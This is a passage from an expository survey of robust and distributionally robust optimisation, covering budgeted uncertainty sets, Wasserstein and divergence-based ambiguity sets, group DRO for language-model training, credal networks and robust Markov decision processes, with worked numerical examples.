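using the nominal coefficients for a, and let the solver choose z and the pⱼ together with x. For the lorry with Γ = 2, the choice z = 2, p₁ = p₂ = 0 and p₃ = 1 gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 kg, which matches the 65 kg in the table. A constraint with n uncertain coefficients needs n + 1 extra variables of this kind, and if the decision variables can be negative, a few more linear constraints express their sizes.

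The 2002 paper proves that the robust counterpart of a linear programme is also a linear programme if linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, and a conic quadratic programme if ellipsoids describe it. For problems with quadratic constraints, however, even a box-shaped uncertainty set can make the exact robust counterpart NP-hard. No efficient general algorithm is known for such problems, so designers have to use a more cautious approximation.

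### How often a budget fails

The budgeted guarantee always holds for errors inside the set. Bertsimas and Sim also bounded the risk from errors outside it, assuming the errors are independent, symmetric about zero and never larger than their stated maximums. Errors in opposite directions then partly cancel, so the total rarely exceeds the protected margin, even if many coefficients are wrong.

They first show that a violation requires a weighted sum of the n errors, with weights between 0 and 1, to exceed Γ. For a symmetric error e between −1 and 1 and any positive θ, the average of exp(θe) is at most exp(θ²/2), and a weight below 1 can only reduce it. Multiplying these averages for n independent errors and applying Markov's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ). This is smallest when θ = Γ/n, and the result is

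probability of violation ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n).

The margin therefore has to grow only with the square root of n. An ellipsoid has the bound exp(−Ω²/2), which equals the budgeted set's bound when Γ = Ω√n. With that choice, the budgeted set contains every error pattern that lies in both the ellipsoid and the box, so it is at least as cautious as their intersection.

Bertsimas and Sim also derived a tighter bound. When n + Γ is an even number, it is the probability that n tosses of a fair coin give at least Γ more heads than tails, and for other values it interpolates. No better bound of this kind exists, because errors that always sit at plus or minus their maximum can attain it. To keep the risk of violating one constraint below 1%, the designer needs these budgets:

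| Uncertain coefficients (n) | Γ from the simple bound | Γ from the tighter bound | Tighter Γ as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

The lorry carries too few items for either bound to be very useful. With Γ = 1, the simple bound puts the chance of overloading at no more than 85%, and the tighter one at no more than 50%. If each weight is at its upper or lower limit with equal probability, the true chance is 25%.

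### The price of robustness

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a knapsack problem, which involved choosing the most valuable selection from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. Each weight could be wrong by up to 10%. The best selection was worth 5,592 if these errors were ignored. Full protection reduced this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With Γ at about 37, the value was 5,506, a loss of 1.5%, and the probability of exceeding the limit was at most 0.57%. Most of the loss under full protection therefore came from guarding against combinations of errors that would almost never occur if the premise was true.

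For PILOT4, by contrast, Bertsimas and Sim found that full protection against errors of up to 2% in the uncertain coefficients worsened the objective by about 7%. Accepting a small risk reduced this loss only slightly, because each constraint has at most 29 uncertain coefficients, which leaves less room for errors to cancel. The NETLIB study's figure of under 1% is consistent with this, because that study allowed errors one-twentieth as large.

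Robustness can also require almost no loss of performance. The 2002 paper describes the design of a truss, a framework of thin bars, that should bend as little as possible under a given load. The nominal design was so specialised that a stray load 1% the size of the intended one could bend it 17 times as much as the intended load did. The robust design bent only 0.24% more than the nominal one under the intended load, and it was almost as stiff under every stray load in the set.

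A solution that ignores uncertainty about the data may be worse even by the standard it was designed for. Bertsimas and colleagues compared methods of dividing an investment among ten assets and cash, using 300 months of past returns. Investors wanted high expected returns and a low probability of losing money. The exact stochastic method, which treated the past returns as the true distribution, took about 5.2 hours to solve eight problems, whereas 600 robust problems took under ten minutes. When future returns followed that distribution, the exact method reduced the probability of loss by at most 2 to 3 percentage points compared with the robust methods. After the researchers changed each return at random by up to 2%, at least one robust method beat the exact method in every case. The budgeted portfolios had looked too cautious before the changes, but the changes hardly affected them. This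 was a single random trial, though Bertsimas and colleagues call its results typical.

### When the errors move together

The probability bounds require the errors to be independent, but errors often share a cause. If one faulty scale weighed all the goods, or one hot summer lowered every crop yield, the errors have the same sign and do not cancel.

With 200 coefficients of equal effect, Γ = 33.9 should keep the risk below 1%. But if all the errors move together and are equally likely to be at their upper or lower limits, the total error is either +200 or −200. A binding constraint then fails half the time for every Γ below 200, the same rate as with no protection.

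Symmetry matters just as much. Suppose the errors are independent but the scale reads low, so that true weights are on average 1.7% above their nominal values. That average error is 17% of the 10% maximum, so over 200 items the total error averages 34. The constraint then fails about half the time, even though every weight is within its permitted interval.

The probability bound for ellipsoids also depends on the errors being independent. With Ω = 5.26, independent errors violate a constraint with probability at most one in a million. If the designer knows only the covariances of the errors, the manual chapter gives only Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability to 1/Ω², or 3.6%. If the designer computed the covariances by wrongly assuming independence, even that limit fails. The guarantee for every value inside the set holds in all these cases, because it uses no probabilities.

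Bertsimas and Sim offer a version for correlated data. The designer writes each coefficient as its nominal value plus contributions from several independent sources of error, and applies the budget to the sources instead of the coefficients. If one faulty scale is the only source of error for the lorry, Γ = 1 allows it to raise all three weights by 10%, which gives the correct required capacity of 66 kg. The probability bounds hold again, with n as the number of sources. But the designer has to know the sources. A common cause missing from the list is an unknown unknown, even if every coefficient has a generous interval.

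### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

Ben-Tal and colleagues defend robust optimisation against the usual complaint that it plans for cases that will never occur, arguing that engineers often want this caution. The designer of a railway bridge typically makes parts 30 to 50% stronger than the calculations require to cover errors in the model, and enlarging an uncertainty set serves the same purpose. Adding such a margin to a probability model is harder because the probabilities must add up to one, so making one scenario more likely makes others less likely.

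They also doubt that a probabilistic guarantee always means much. A call centre with thousands of customers can sensibly plan for a fraction of them to wait too long, but a person saves for a pension only once and cannot average over many attempts, so a small probability of ruin is less reassuring. For a problem like PILOT4, the true coefficients are fixed numbers that nobody knows exactly, so it is unclear what their probability distribution would describe.

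These replies justify using a set, but not the size of any particular set. Fixing the decision in advance also causes some of the pessimism. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a small example with two uncertain coefficients, each between 0.5 and 1.5, that always add up to 2. The problem has a solution with objective value 1 whatever the coefficients are, but its robust counterpart has no solution, because no single decision works both when the first coefficient is 0.5 and when the second is. The robust counterpart is the wrong model if the decision-maker can wait until the coefficients are known. Nemirovski's lectures describe "adjustable" versions in which later decisions depend on what has happened by then.

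The set can also be too small, since a basic robust counterpart gives no guarantee for data just outside U. Nemirovski covers a "globalised" version, which allows a constraint to be violated outside U by at most an amount proportional to the distance from U. The guarantee then weakens gradually instead of ending at the boundary, but somebody still has to choose U and how fast the permitted violation grows with distance.

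Designers have often chosen Γ and the intervals by judgment. In *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) derive them from past observations instead. They consider problems with uncertain costs, where the goal is to minimise the cost in the worst of N observed scenarios. This is usually NP-hard when the decisions are combinatorial, such as choosing a route. With a budgeted set, the problem is in principle no harder than the nominal one, so they look for a budgeted set that resembles the observations.

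The guarantee depends on two scaling factors, α and β. The factor α must be large enough that the observed cost vectors and their mixtures, multiplied by α, cover every cost vector in the budgeted set. The factor β must be large enough that the budgeted set, multiplied by β, covers every observation. The best decision for the budgeted set then has a worst observed cost at most αβ times the lowest achievable. In the paper's illustration, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the decision's worst observed cost is at most 56% above the lowest achievable. Computing β is easy, while computing α is NP-hard in general, but in the paper's experiments fast approximate methods found sets with guarantees close to the best possible.

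This removes some guesswork about the shape of the set. But the guarantee compares decisions on the observed scenarios and does not give the probability that the next scenario will resemble them. If the record contains no drought, nothing in the data would lead the method to include one.

### Regularisation as robustness

Dietterich listed robust optimisation and regularisation as separate ideas for dealing with known unknowns. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2009) that the two are the same in one important case.

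A support vector machine learns to sort examples into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Each example is a list of numbers x with a label y of +1 or −1. Training sets the weights w and an offset b, and the machine predicts the sign of w·x + b. Its loss on an example is zero if y(w·x + b) is at least 1, and 1 − y(w·x + b) otherwise. Training usually minimises the total loss plus a penalty on large weights, such as c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and c is a constant.

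Another version of the problem has no penalty, but allows an adversary to move the training examples by distances that add up to at most c. The machine has to minimise the total loss after the worst such change. Xu and colleagues proved that this problem is identical to the one with the penalty if no choice of w and b classifies all the training examples correctly.

Moving an example by a distance r changes w·x by at most r‖w‖, and its loss rises by at most the same amount. The adversary can therefore add at most c‖w‖ to the total. To show that the adversary can always add this much, take an example that the machine misclassifies. Its loss is positive, so moving it further in the wrong direction raises the loss by the full r‖w‖. If the adversary uses the whole budget on this example, the total rises by exactly c‖w‖.

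The last step fails if the machine classifies every example correctly by more than the margin needed for zero loss. The adversary then has to use part of the budget before causing any loss, so the penalty overstates the damage.

Under the theorem, the constant c is a budget of uncertainty in units of distance, and the type of penalty corresponds to the type of disturbance. If the designer measures each disturbance by its largest change to any one feature, the matching penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to zero. Xu and colleagues also used robustness to give a new proof that support vector machines approach the best achievable error as the data grow. The proof treats new examples as disturbed copies of old ones.

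The theorem doesn't guarantee that a regularised machine withstands changes to the inputs it meets in use, because the adversary in the theorem alters the training data. The budget c covers all the examples together, so with 10,000 examples the average is c/10,000 each. The theorem limits the rise in total training loss and doesn't certify the label of any single new input. It also requires predictions to be linear in the disturbed quantities, so proofs about how neural networks respond to bounded input changes need other methods.

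## Guarantees when the probabilities are themselves uncertain

A designer who has past data usually knows more about an uncertain quantity than its range, but less than its exact distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) suits this situation. The designer chooses an ambiguity set 𝒫 of distributions that seem possible and looks for the decision x whose expected loss is lowest under the worst of them:

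minimise over x the largest value, over all P in 𝒫, of E_P[loss(x, Z)]

Here Z is the uncertain quantity and E_P is the average under the distribution P. The two extreme cases are planning with a single noise model and planning for every value in an uncertainty set.

Kuhn and colleagues connect distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which plans for the worst distribution in a set 𝒫, to a preference that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even though the unknown urn may offer better odds. A simpler reason to plan for the worst distribution is that, if 𝒫 contains the true distribution, the true expected loss cannot exceed the largest expected loss under any distribution in 𝒫.

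### Known moments

In 1958, Herbert Scarf studied how many papers a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Many regard this study as the first work on distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Suppose a newsvendor pays $1 for each paper, sells it for $4 and throws away unsold copies. Demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Scarf's solution is to order 111.5 papers, which gives an expected profit of at least $265 for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. In the worst case, demand takes only two values, about 88 with probability 75% and 135 with probability 25%. If demand is Gaussian, the best order is 113.5 papers, and ordering 111.5 lowers the expected profit by only 12 cents.

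This ambiguity set contains every distribution with the same mean and variance, including those that give probability to values nobody has seen before. It excludes distributions with a different mean, although a change in the mean may well be the greater danger. In 2010, Delage and Ye proposed a set that also allows for errors in the estimated moments. The designer can make this set large enough to contain the true distribution with any desired confidence.

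A set of distributions defined by mean and variance stays large even if the designer knows both exactly, because very different distributions can share them. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, note that decisions based on such moment sets therefore need not approach the true optimum as the sample grows. Adding higher moments would narrow the set but generally makes the problem NP-hard.

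### Divergence from the data

Another approach is to include every distribution within some radius of the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N observations a probability of 1/N. Suppose a project has returned $10,000 in nine of the past ten years and nothing in the other. The average return is $9,000.

One way to measure the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(P/empirical) under the new distribution P. A radius of 0.044 allows the probability of a zero return to double from 10% to 20%, which lowers the worst expected return to 8. A radius of 0.51 allows it to reach 50%, which lowers the worst expected return to 5. No radius allows a negative return, because the empirical distribution gives it a probability of zero and the divergence would be infinite. The set therefore covers only changes in how often recorded outcomes occur. Zhang, Mao and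 Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, point out that this restriction may limit performance on new data.

The related χ² divergence averages the squared relative changes in probability. For a small radius r, the worst expected loss is approximately the average loss plus √r times the standard deviation of the loss. This is exact in the example, where the worst expected return is 9 − 3√r until it reaches zero. Optimising against such a set therefore penalises decisions whose losses vary a lot.

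Some measures, such as total variation, allow unseen outcomes. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A radius of 0.1 allows 10% of the probability to move to any outcome. Moving it from a return of 10 to a return of 9 uses as much of the radius as moving it to a return of −1,000, so the worst expected return can be arbitrarily low unless the designer sets a lower limit on returns.

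### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far the probability moves. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to piles of sand. The simplest version of the distance is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. In the example, a radius of 1 allows every return to fall by 1, one observation in ten to fall by 10, or 1% of the probability to move to returns that are 100 lower. Each change lowers the expected return to 8.

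| Ambiguity set | Lowest expected return | Highest probability of a return of −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution only | 9 | 0 |
| Mean 9, standard deviation 3 | 9 | 2.4% |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.044 | 8 | 0 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1, returns of at least −10 | 7 | 10% |
| Wasserstein, radius 1 | 8 | 10% |

The Wasserstein distance also leads to a simple guarantee. A loss has Lipschitz constant L if moving the outcome by a distance r changes the loss by at most Lr. Take any distribution P within a distance ε of the data. Some plan turns the empirical distribution into P while moving the probability by at most ε on average. The loss of each piece rises by at most L times the distance it moves, so the average loss rises by at most εL:

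E_P[loss] ≤ average loss on the data + εL

No smaller bound is possible if the loss is convex and the uncertain quantity can take any value. In the example, the loss is the negative of the return, so L = 1 and the expected return falls by at most 1.

For the support vector machine of the previous section, L is ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, if only the inputs change. The bound is then the average training loss plus ε‖w‖. The theorem of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor has the same penalty, with ε equal to their total budget c divided by the number of examples. Unlike that theorem, the Wasserstein bound also limits the average loss on new inputs if their distribution lies within ε of the training data. It still does not certify any single input.

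Robustness and regularisation do not always give the same answer. Zhang and colleagues study quantile regression, which can predict, for example, the level that demand will stay below 90% of the time. When they use versions of the Wasserstein distance that count long moves more heavily, the robust method gives the same slopes as a regularised one but raises the 90% forecast by an amount proportional to the radius. This can help because ordinary estimates of high quantiles tend to be too low.

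The Lipschitz bound does not apply to losses that jump. If the loss is 1 when a car hits an obstacle and 0 otherwise, a tiny movement can change it from 0 to 1, so no finite L exists. Kuhn and colleagues add that computing L is NP-hard even for some convex losses.

### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint does not account for how bad a failure is. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α does, because it is the average outcome over the worst share α of cases. Of the project's ten equally likely returns, the worst 20% are the 0 and one of the 10s, so the CVaR at the 20% level is 5. At the 10% level it is 0, and at 100% it is the ordinary average of 9. If the bad return were −1,000 instead of 0, the CVaR at the 20% level would fall to −495, but the 20% quantile would still be 10.

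CVaR is also the worst-case expectation when an adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this form. At the 20% level the factor is five, so the adversary raises the probability of the zero return from 10% to 50% and leaves 50% on the returns of 10, which gives an expectation of 5. In general, the adversary lowers the expectation most by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/α until they sum to one. The result is the average over the worst share α. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) uses the same equivalence for sequences of decisions, where CVaR is harder to optimise.

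If a group makes up at least 20% of a population, no outcome can be more than five times as likely in the group as in the whole population. This satisfies the limit on the factor for CVaR at the 20% level, so the group's average return is at least that CVaR, even if nobody has identified the group. But CVaR offers no protection against outcomes that the model leaves out, because their probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied by five.

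### What a finite sample guarantees

Suppose the designer builds the ambiguity set from a sample so that it contains the true distribution with probability at least 1−η. Then, with at least that probability, the worst expected loss over the set is an upper bound on the true expected loss for every decision at once. The guarantee has to cover all decisions because optimisation tends to select those that happened to look good in the sample.

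According to *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), Esfahani and Kuhn gave the first such performance guarantee for Wasserstein sets. The radius comes from a theorem about how quickly the empirical distribution approaches the true one. The theorem assumes the N observations are independent draws from the true distribution and extreme values are rare enough. With d uncertain quantities, where d is more than two, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/d). Halving it takes 2^d times as much data, which is 8 times as much for three quantities and 1,024 times for ten. This rate is essentially the best possible, so a better proof cannot remove the problem.

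Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the theorem's radius also depends on features of the unknown distribution. The designer therefore has to assume something about rare values before the data can guarantee anything. The theorem's argument doesn't work for Kullback–Leibler sets if the true distribution is continuous, because no continuous distribution lies within a finite divergence of a finite sample. Other arguments still give confidence bounds on the loss.

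Later results ease the dimension problem by bounding the loss in the problem at hand instead of locating the whole distribution. In linear prediction, for instance, the prediction depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs, so the problem is in effect one-dimensional. Kuhn and colleagues report several results in which the margin shrinks like N^(−1/2), and Zhang and colleagues prove one for quantile regression. Halving the margin then takes four times as much data in any dimension. But the set may no longer contain the true distribution, so a designer who reuses it for a different loss may lose the guarantee.

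All these radii allow only for sampling error. If the distribution shifts by a Wasserstein distance of up to γ after the designer collects the data, adding γ to the radius restores the guarantee. The designer cannot tell from the old data how large a future shift will be, and Long and colleagues assume a known limit on its size.

### Choosing the radius by cross-validation

Designers rarely use the radius from the theorem. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) calls it pessimistic because it ignores the loss function, and names cross-validation as the most popular alternative. The designer splits the data into several parts, solves the problem with many candidate radii on all but one part, and tests each solution on the part left out. After repeating this for every part, the designer keeps the radius with the best results. Esfahani and Kuhn also chose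 radii by cross-validation in the experiments in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015).

A radius chosen by cross-validation may give good decisions, but it can be too small for the set to contain the true distribution. The worst expected loss over the set is then no longer a proven upper bound on the true expected loss. The designer can still obtain a narrower guarantee by testing the final decision on data not used to choose it. If the loss is bounded, this test gives a standard confidence bound on the expected loss of that one decision. Neither method prepares for distribution shift, because the test data come from the same source as the rest. For example, if the data include no market crash, cross-validation does not favour a radius large enough to cover one.

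### Excluding implausible distributions

Critics of DRO say that it optimises for distributions nobody expects. Tsang and Shehadeh note that the worst distribution often has only a few possible values, like the two in the newsvendor's case, even if the true one is continuous. They propose minimising a weighted average of the loss on the data and the worst expected loss. With equal weights, the project's average return of 9 and worst case of 8 combine to give 8.5. The weighted problem is itself a DRO problem with a smaller ambiguity set, so existing solution methods still work.

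Another remedy restricts where probability can move. In a Wasserstein ball, the worst-case distribution can use the whole budget in one region, even though sampling errors usually spread across all regions. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the range of outcomes into regions and gives each its own budget. In the paper's simulations, this could lead to better decisions than a single ball, but finite-sample guarantees are left for later work.

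Designers can also use the knowledge that errors are independent. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure* (Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two independent errors from the same distribution, where the loss is half their squared difference. If the average squared error is at most ρ, the worst expected loss is ρ. An ordinary Wasserstein ball for the pair allows the errors to always be equal and opposite, which raises the worst expected loss to 2ρ. Requiring independence removes this case, but it makes the ambiguity set non-convex and the problem generally intractable. Kharitenko and colleagues therefore solve a series of easier problems that give successively tighter upper bounds.

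### Training for the worst group

If the designer can name the groups in the data, the ambiguity set can consist of all mixtures of those groups. Group DRO trains a model to minimise its loss under the worst mixture, which puts all its weight on the group with the highest average loss. Suppose 90% of the training data come from group A, with an average loss of 1, and 10% from group B, with an average loss of 4. If a change to the model would lower B's loss to 2 but raise A's to 1.5, ordinary training would not make this change, because the overall average would rise from 1.3 to 1.55. Group DRO would make it, because the highest group loss would fall from 4 to 2.

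The guarantee covers any change in the sizes of the groups, but not a new group or a change within an existing one. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) traces the approach to Oren et al. (2019), Sagawa et al. (2020), and Duchi and Namkoong (2021). The paper applies group DRO to the later stages of training a language model, where the data come from several sources. The source with the highest loss changes as the model improves, so the training algorithm has to track it.

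In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to train language models on mathematical problems. They grouped the problems by how often the model currently solved them, rather than defining the groups in advance. One method gave more weight to groups with a high average loss. The other kept the average number of attempts per problem fixed but made more attempts at problems where extra attempts would be most informative.

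The baseline, a common method called GRPO, treated all problems alike. Panaganti and colleagues compared the methods by the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts was correct. The table gives the relative improvement over the baseline:

| Model size (parameters) | Reweighting the groups | Reallocating the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.6% |
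| 8 billion | 9.0% | 9.2% |

These accuracy gains are substantial, but they are not robustness guarantees. The proof for the reweighting method is about how well training optimises a smoothed version of the worst-group loss, and it does not bound the error rate on new kinds of problems.

Researchers also apply DRO to alignment, which aims to make a model behave as people want. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the one people preferred more likely. *TPO* (2026) builds a three-level ambiguity set for changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts within a group, and the preferences themselves. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies Kullback–Leibler and χ² sets to short spans of an answer. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a robust version of DPO and its weaknesses: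 people's recorded preferences may be systematically wrong, and the distance between two answers may not match how similar people find them. A larger radius would not reliably solve either problem, because the shape of the ambiguity set also determines which shifts it covers.

### Credal sets

Robust inference, another idea on Dietterich's list, can replace each uncertain distribution with a credal set, a set of distributions that the designer considers possible. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables that gives each variable's probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. *CREPO* (2021) defines a credal network as a Bayesian network with credal sets in place of exact probabilities. Inference in a credal network gives lower and upper bounds on probabilities.

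Suppose a car has a sensor that raises an alarm when it detects ice. The probability of ice is between 1% and 5%. The sensor detects ice with a probability between 90% and 95%, and raises a false alarm on a dry road with a probability between 2% and 10%. After an alarm, Bayes' rule gives the lowest probability of ice when ice is rare, detection is poor and false alarms are common:

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 8%

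The opposite extremes give 71%. Setting every input to the middle of its range gives 32%, but that single figure does not show how little the designer knows.

Such a wide range may not determine what the car should do. If it should slow down whenever the probability of ice exceeds 10%, then it should slow down under some of the permitted distributions but not others. A cautious designer would act on the upper bound, as in DRO. More evidence can resolve the disagreement. If three such sensors all raise an alarm, and their errors are independent, the probability of ice is between 88% and 99.98%, so the car should slow down under every permitted distribution.

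These bounds are tighter than one might expect from the brittleness results of Owhadi and colleagues, because only the listed probabilities vary, and only within their sets. For the same reason, the bounds do not account for a missing variable or a false assumption of independence.

Credal networks also take more computing. In the ice example, the extreme answers occur at the ends of the three intervals, so a program could check all eight combinations. With 30 intervals there are more than a billion. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for polytrees, networks in which at most one path connects any two variables, and that a network with only a few variables can be too hard for exact methods. Ordinary Bayesian networks of this shape are much easier to solve. For credal polytrees in which every variable has two values, such as ice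 or no ice, *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) reports exact algorithms whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the network.

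## Guarantees for sequences of decisions

A driverless car or a delivery drone makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the situation it faces next. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and planners usually look for the policy with the highest expected total reward. They often multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below one, so that distant rewards count for less.

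Designers normally estimate the transition probabilities from data. Badings and colleagues point out that the best policy is usually very sensitive to small errors in these estimates. A robust MDP therefore replaces each set of exact probabilities with a range of possible ones, and the planner looks for the policy that does best when an adversary picks the worst probabilities in that range.

### The robust Bellman equation

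Let v(s) be the highest expected total reward that a policy can guarantee from state s. If the adversary can choose separately for every state and action, v satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a, P(s, a) is the uncertainty set for the transition probabilities, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An ordinary MDP has the same equation without the minimum.

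Suppose a drone can make each delivery fast or slow. A fast flight earns a reward of 2 and damages the parcel with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. A slow flight earns 1 and damages it with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03. Damage reduces the reward by 10. At the midpoints of these ranges, flying fast is better, with an expected reward of 2 − 10 × 0.10 = 1.0, against 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.8 for flying slowly. In the worst case, flying slowly is better, with 0.7 against 0.5.

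If the drone carries on after each delivery and γ is 0.9, the equation becomes v = 0.7 + 0.9v, so v = 7. Value iteration finds this value by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Starting from 0 gives 0.7, then 1.33, then 1.90. Each round reduces the error by a tenth, so the result is within 0.01 of the answer after 63 rounds. Always flying fast would guarantee only 5, although at the midpoints it would earn 10, compared with 8 for always flying slowly.

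Accounting for future losses can change the choice even without an adversary. If damage also meant losing the drone and all its later earnings, flying slowly would be better at the midpoints too (6.8 versus 5.3).

With more than two possible outcomes, the adversary's problem is harder, because the probabilities have to add up to one. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The first probability cannot be lower than 0.6, because the second is at most 0.4.

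### Rectangularity

Rectangularity is the assumption that the adversary chooses separately in each state. It makes the problem tractable because the planner can find the worst probabilities for one state without considering the others. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) reports that Iyengar (2005) and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) proved that the robust Bellman equation is valid when the adversary chooses separately for every state and action. The planner then needs to consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state.

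A weaker version allows the uncertainty to link different actions in the same state. Suppose the drone can pass a building on the left or the right, and a crosswind makes one side worth 0.5 and the other 1.5. If the adversary could choose the wind separately for each action, both sides would be worth 0.5. But the same wind affects both sides, so a drone that picks a side with equal probability expects 1.0 whichever way the wind blows. The best policy may therefore need to randomise.

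Rectangularity is pessimistic when the same cause affects several states. Suppose the drone carries a parcel on both an outward and a return flight, and the uncertainty comes from a steady wind. A headwind raises the probability of damage to the top of its range, and a tailwind lowers it to the bottom. The drone meets a headwind on one flight and a tailwind on the other, so two fast flights have an expected reward of 4 − 10 × (0.15 + 0.05) = 2.0 whichever way the wind blows. Two slow flights have 1.6. But a rectangular model allows a headwind in both directions, which lowers the worst-case expected reward to 1.0 for fast flights and 1.4 for slow ones. The planner therefore flies slowly and gives up 0.4 in expected reward to guard against headwinds on both flights, which a steady wind cannot produce.

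In return, the rectangular guarantee still holds if the wind turns during the trip, because an adversary that can change its choice over time is no more powerful in the rectangular case than one that cannot, as *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) notes.

### The cost of dropping it

The Bellman equation works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. In the steady wind, it would find the worst wind for the return flight and then the worst wind for the outward flight, but these are opposites and cannot both occur. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that equations of this type typically fail when transition probabilities in different states share parameters. The best policy may also depend on what has happened so far, because damage on the way out suggests a headwind, and so a tailwind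 on the way back.

Without rectangularity, the general problem is strongly NP-hard even for convex uncertainty sets, according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). Even calculating the worst case of a given policy can be this hard. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a policy within a certain distance of the best is also NP-hard when the transition probabilities are rectangular but the costs are not.

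Researchers have looked for sets that link states but still allow dynamic programming, which solves such problems through Bellman equations. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang prove that only rectangular sets work with every reward. Some others work if the reward does not depend on the next state. One example is r-rectangularity, in which all transition probabilities are mixtures of a few shared factors that vary independently. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that a policy's worst case over such a set is the same as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it, so using the more realistic set does not make the guarantee less pessimistic.

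Other uncertainty sets need special methods. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers one called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", which limits how many states can depart from their nominal probabilities. This limit resembles the budget of uncertainty for a single decision.

| The adversary chooses | A sufficient kind of policy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each state and action | One fixed action per state | Polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, if linear constraints describe the sets |
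| Separately for each state, but jointly for its actions | Random choice with fixed odds in each state, if the sets are convex | Value iteration gives approximate answers; exact answers are harder |
| Jointly for all states | May need to remember the past | Strongly NP-hard in general |

The polynomial-time result in the first row comes from *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026), which proves it for robust policy iteration. This algorithm calculates the worst case of the current policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. The paper also shows that an algorithm that stays polynomial when the discount factor is part of the input would solve parity games, a class of games on graphs, in polynomial time, which is a long-standing open problem.

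Other researchers in 2026 looked for strongly polynomial algorithms, in which the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the data have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) gives one for sets that limit the largest change in any one probability. Asadi and colleagues extended this to sets that limit the sum of the changes. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to general intervals and Wasserstein balls. They also wrote the whole problem as a single linear programme, which earlier researchers had not done without approximation.

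Zhong and Ye's proof shows why policy iteration is fast. Each update shrinks the gap to the best guarantee to at most γ times its previous size. After enough updates, the gap is smaller than the loss that the worst action in the earlier policy would cause, so no later policy can use that action. When γ is 0.9, eliminating an action in this way takes at most 29 updates. A problem with 1,000 states and three actions in each has at most 2,000 actions to eliminate, so it needs at most 58,000 updates, although it has about 10⁴⁷⁷ possible policies. When γ is 0.99, the limit rises to about a million updates.

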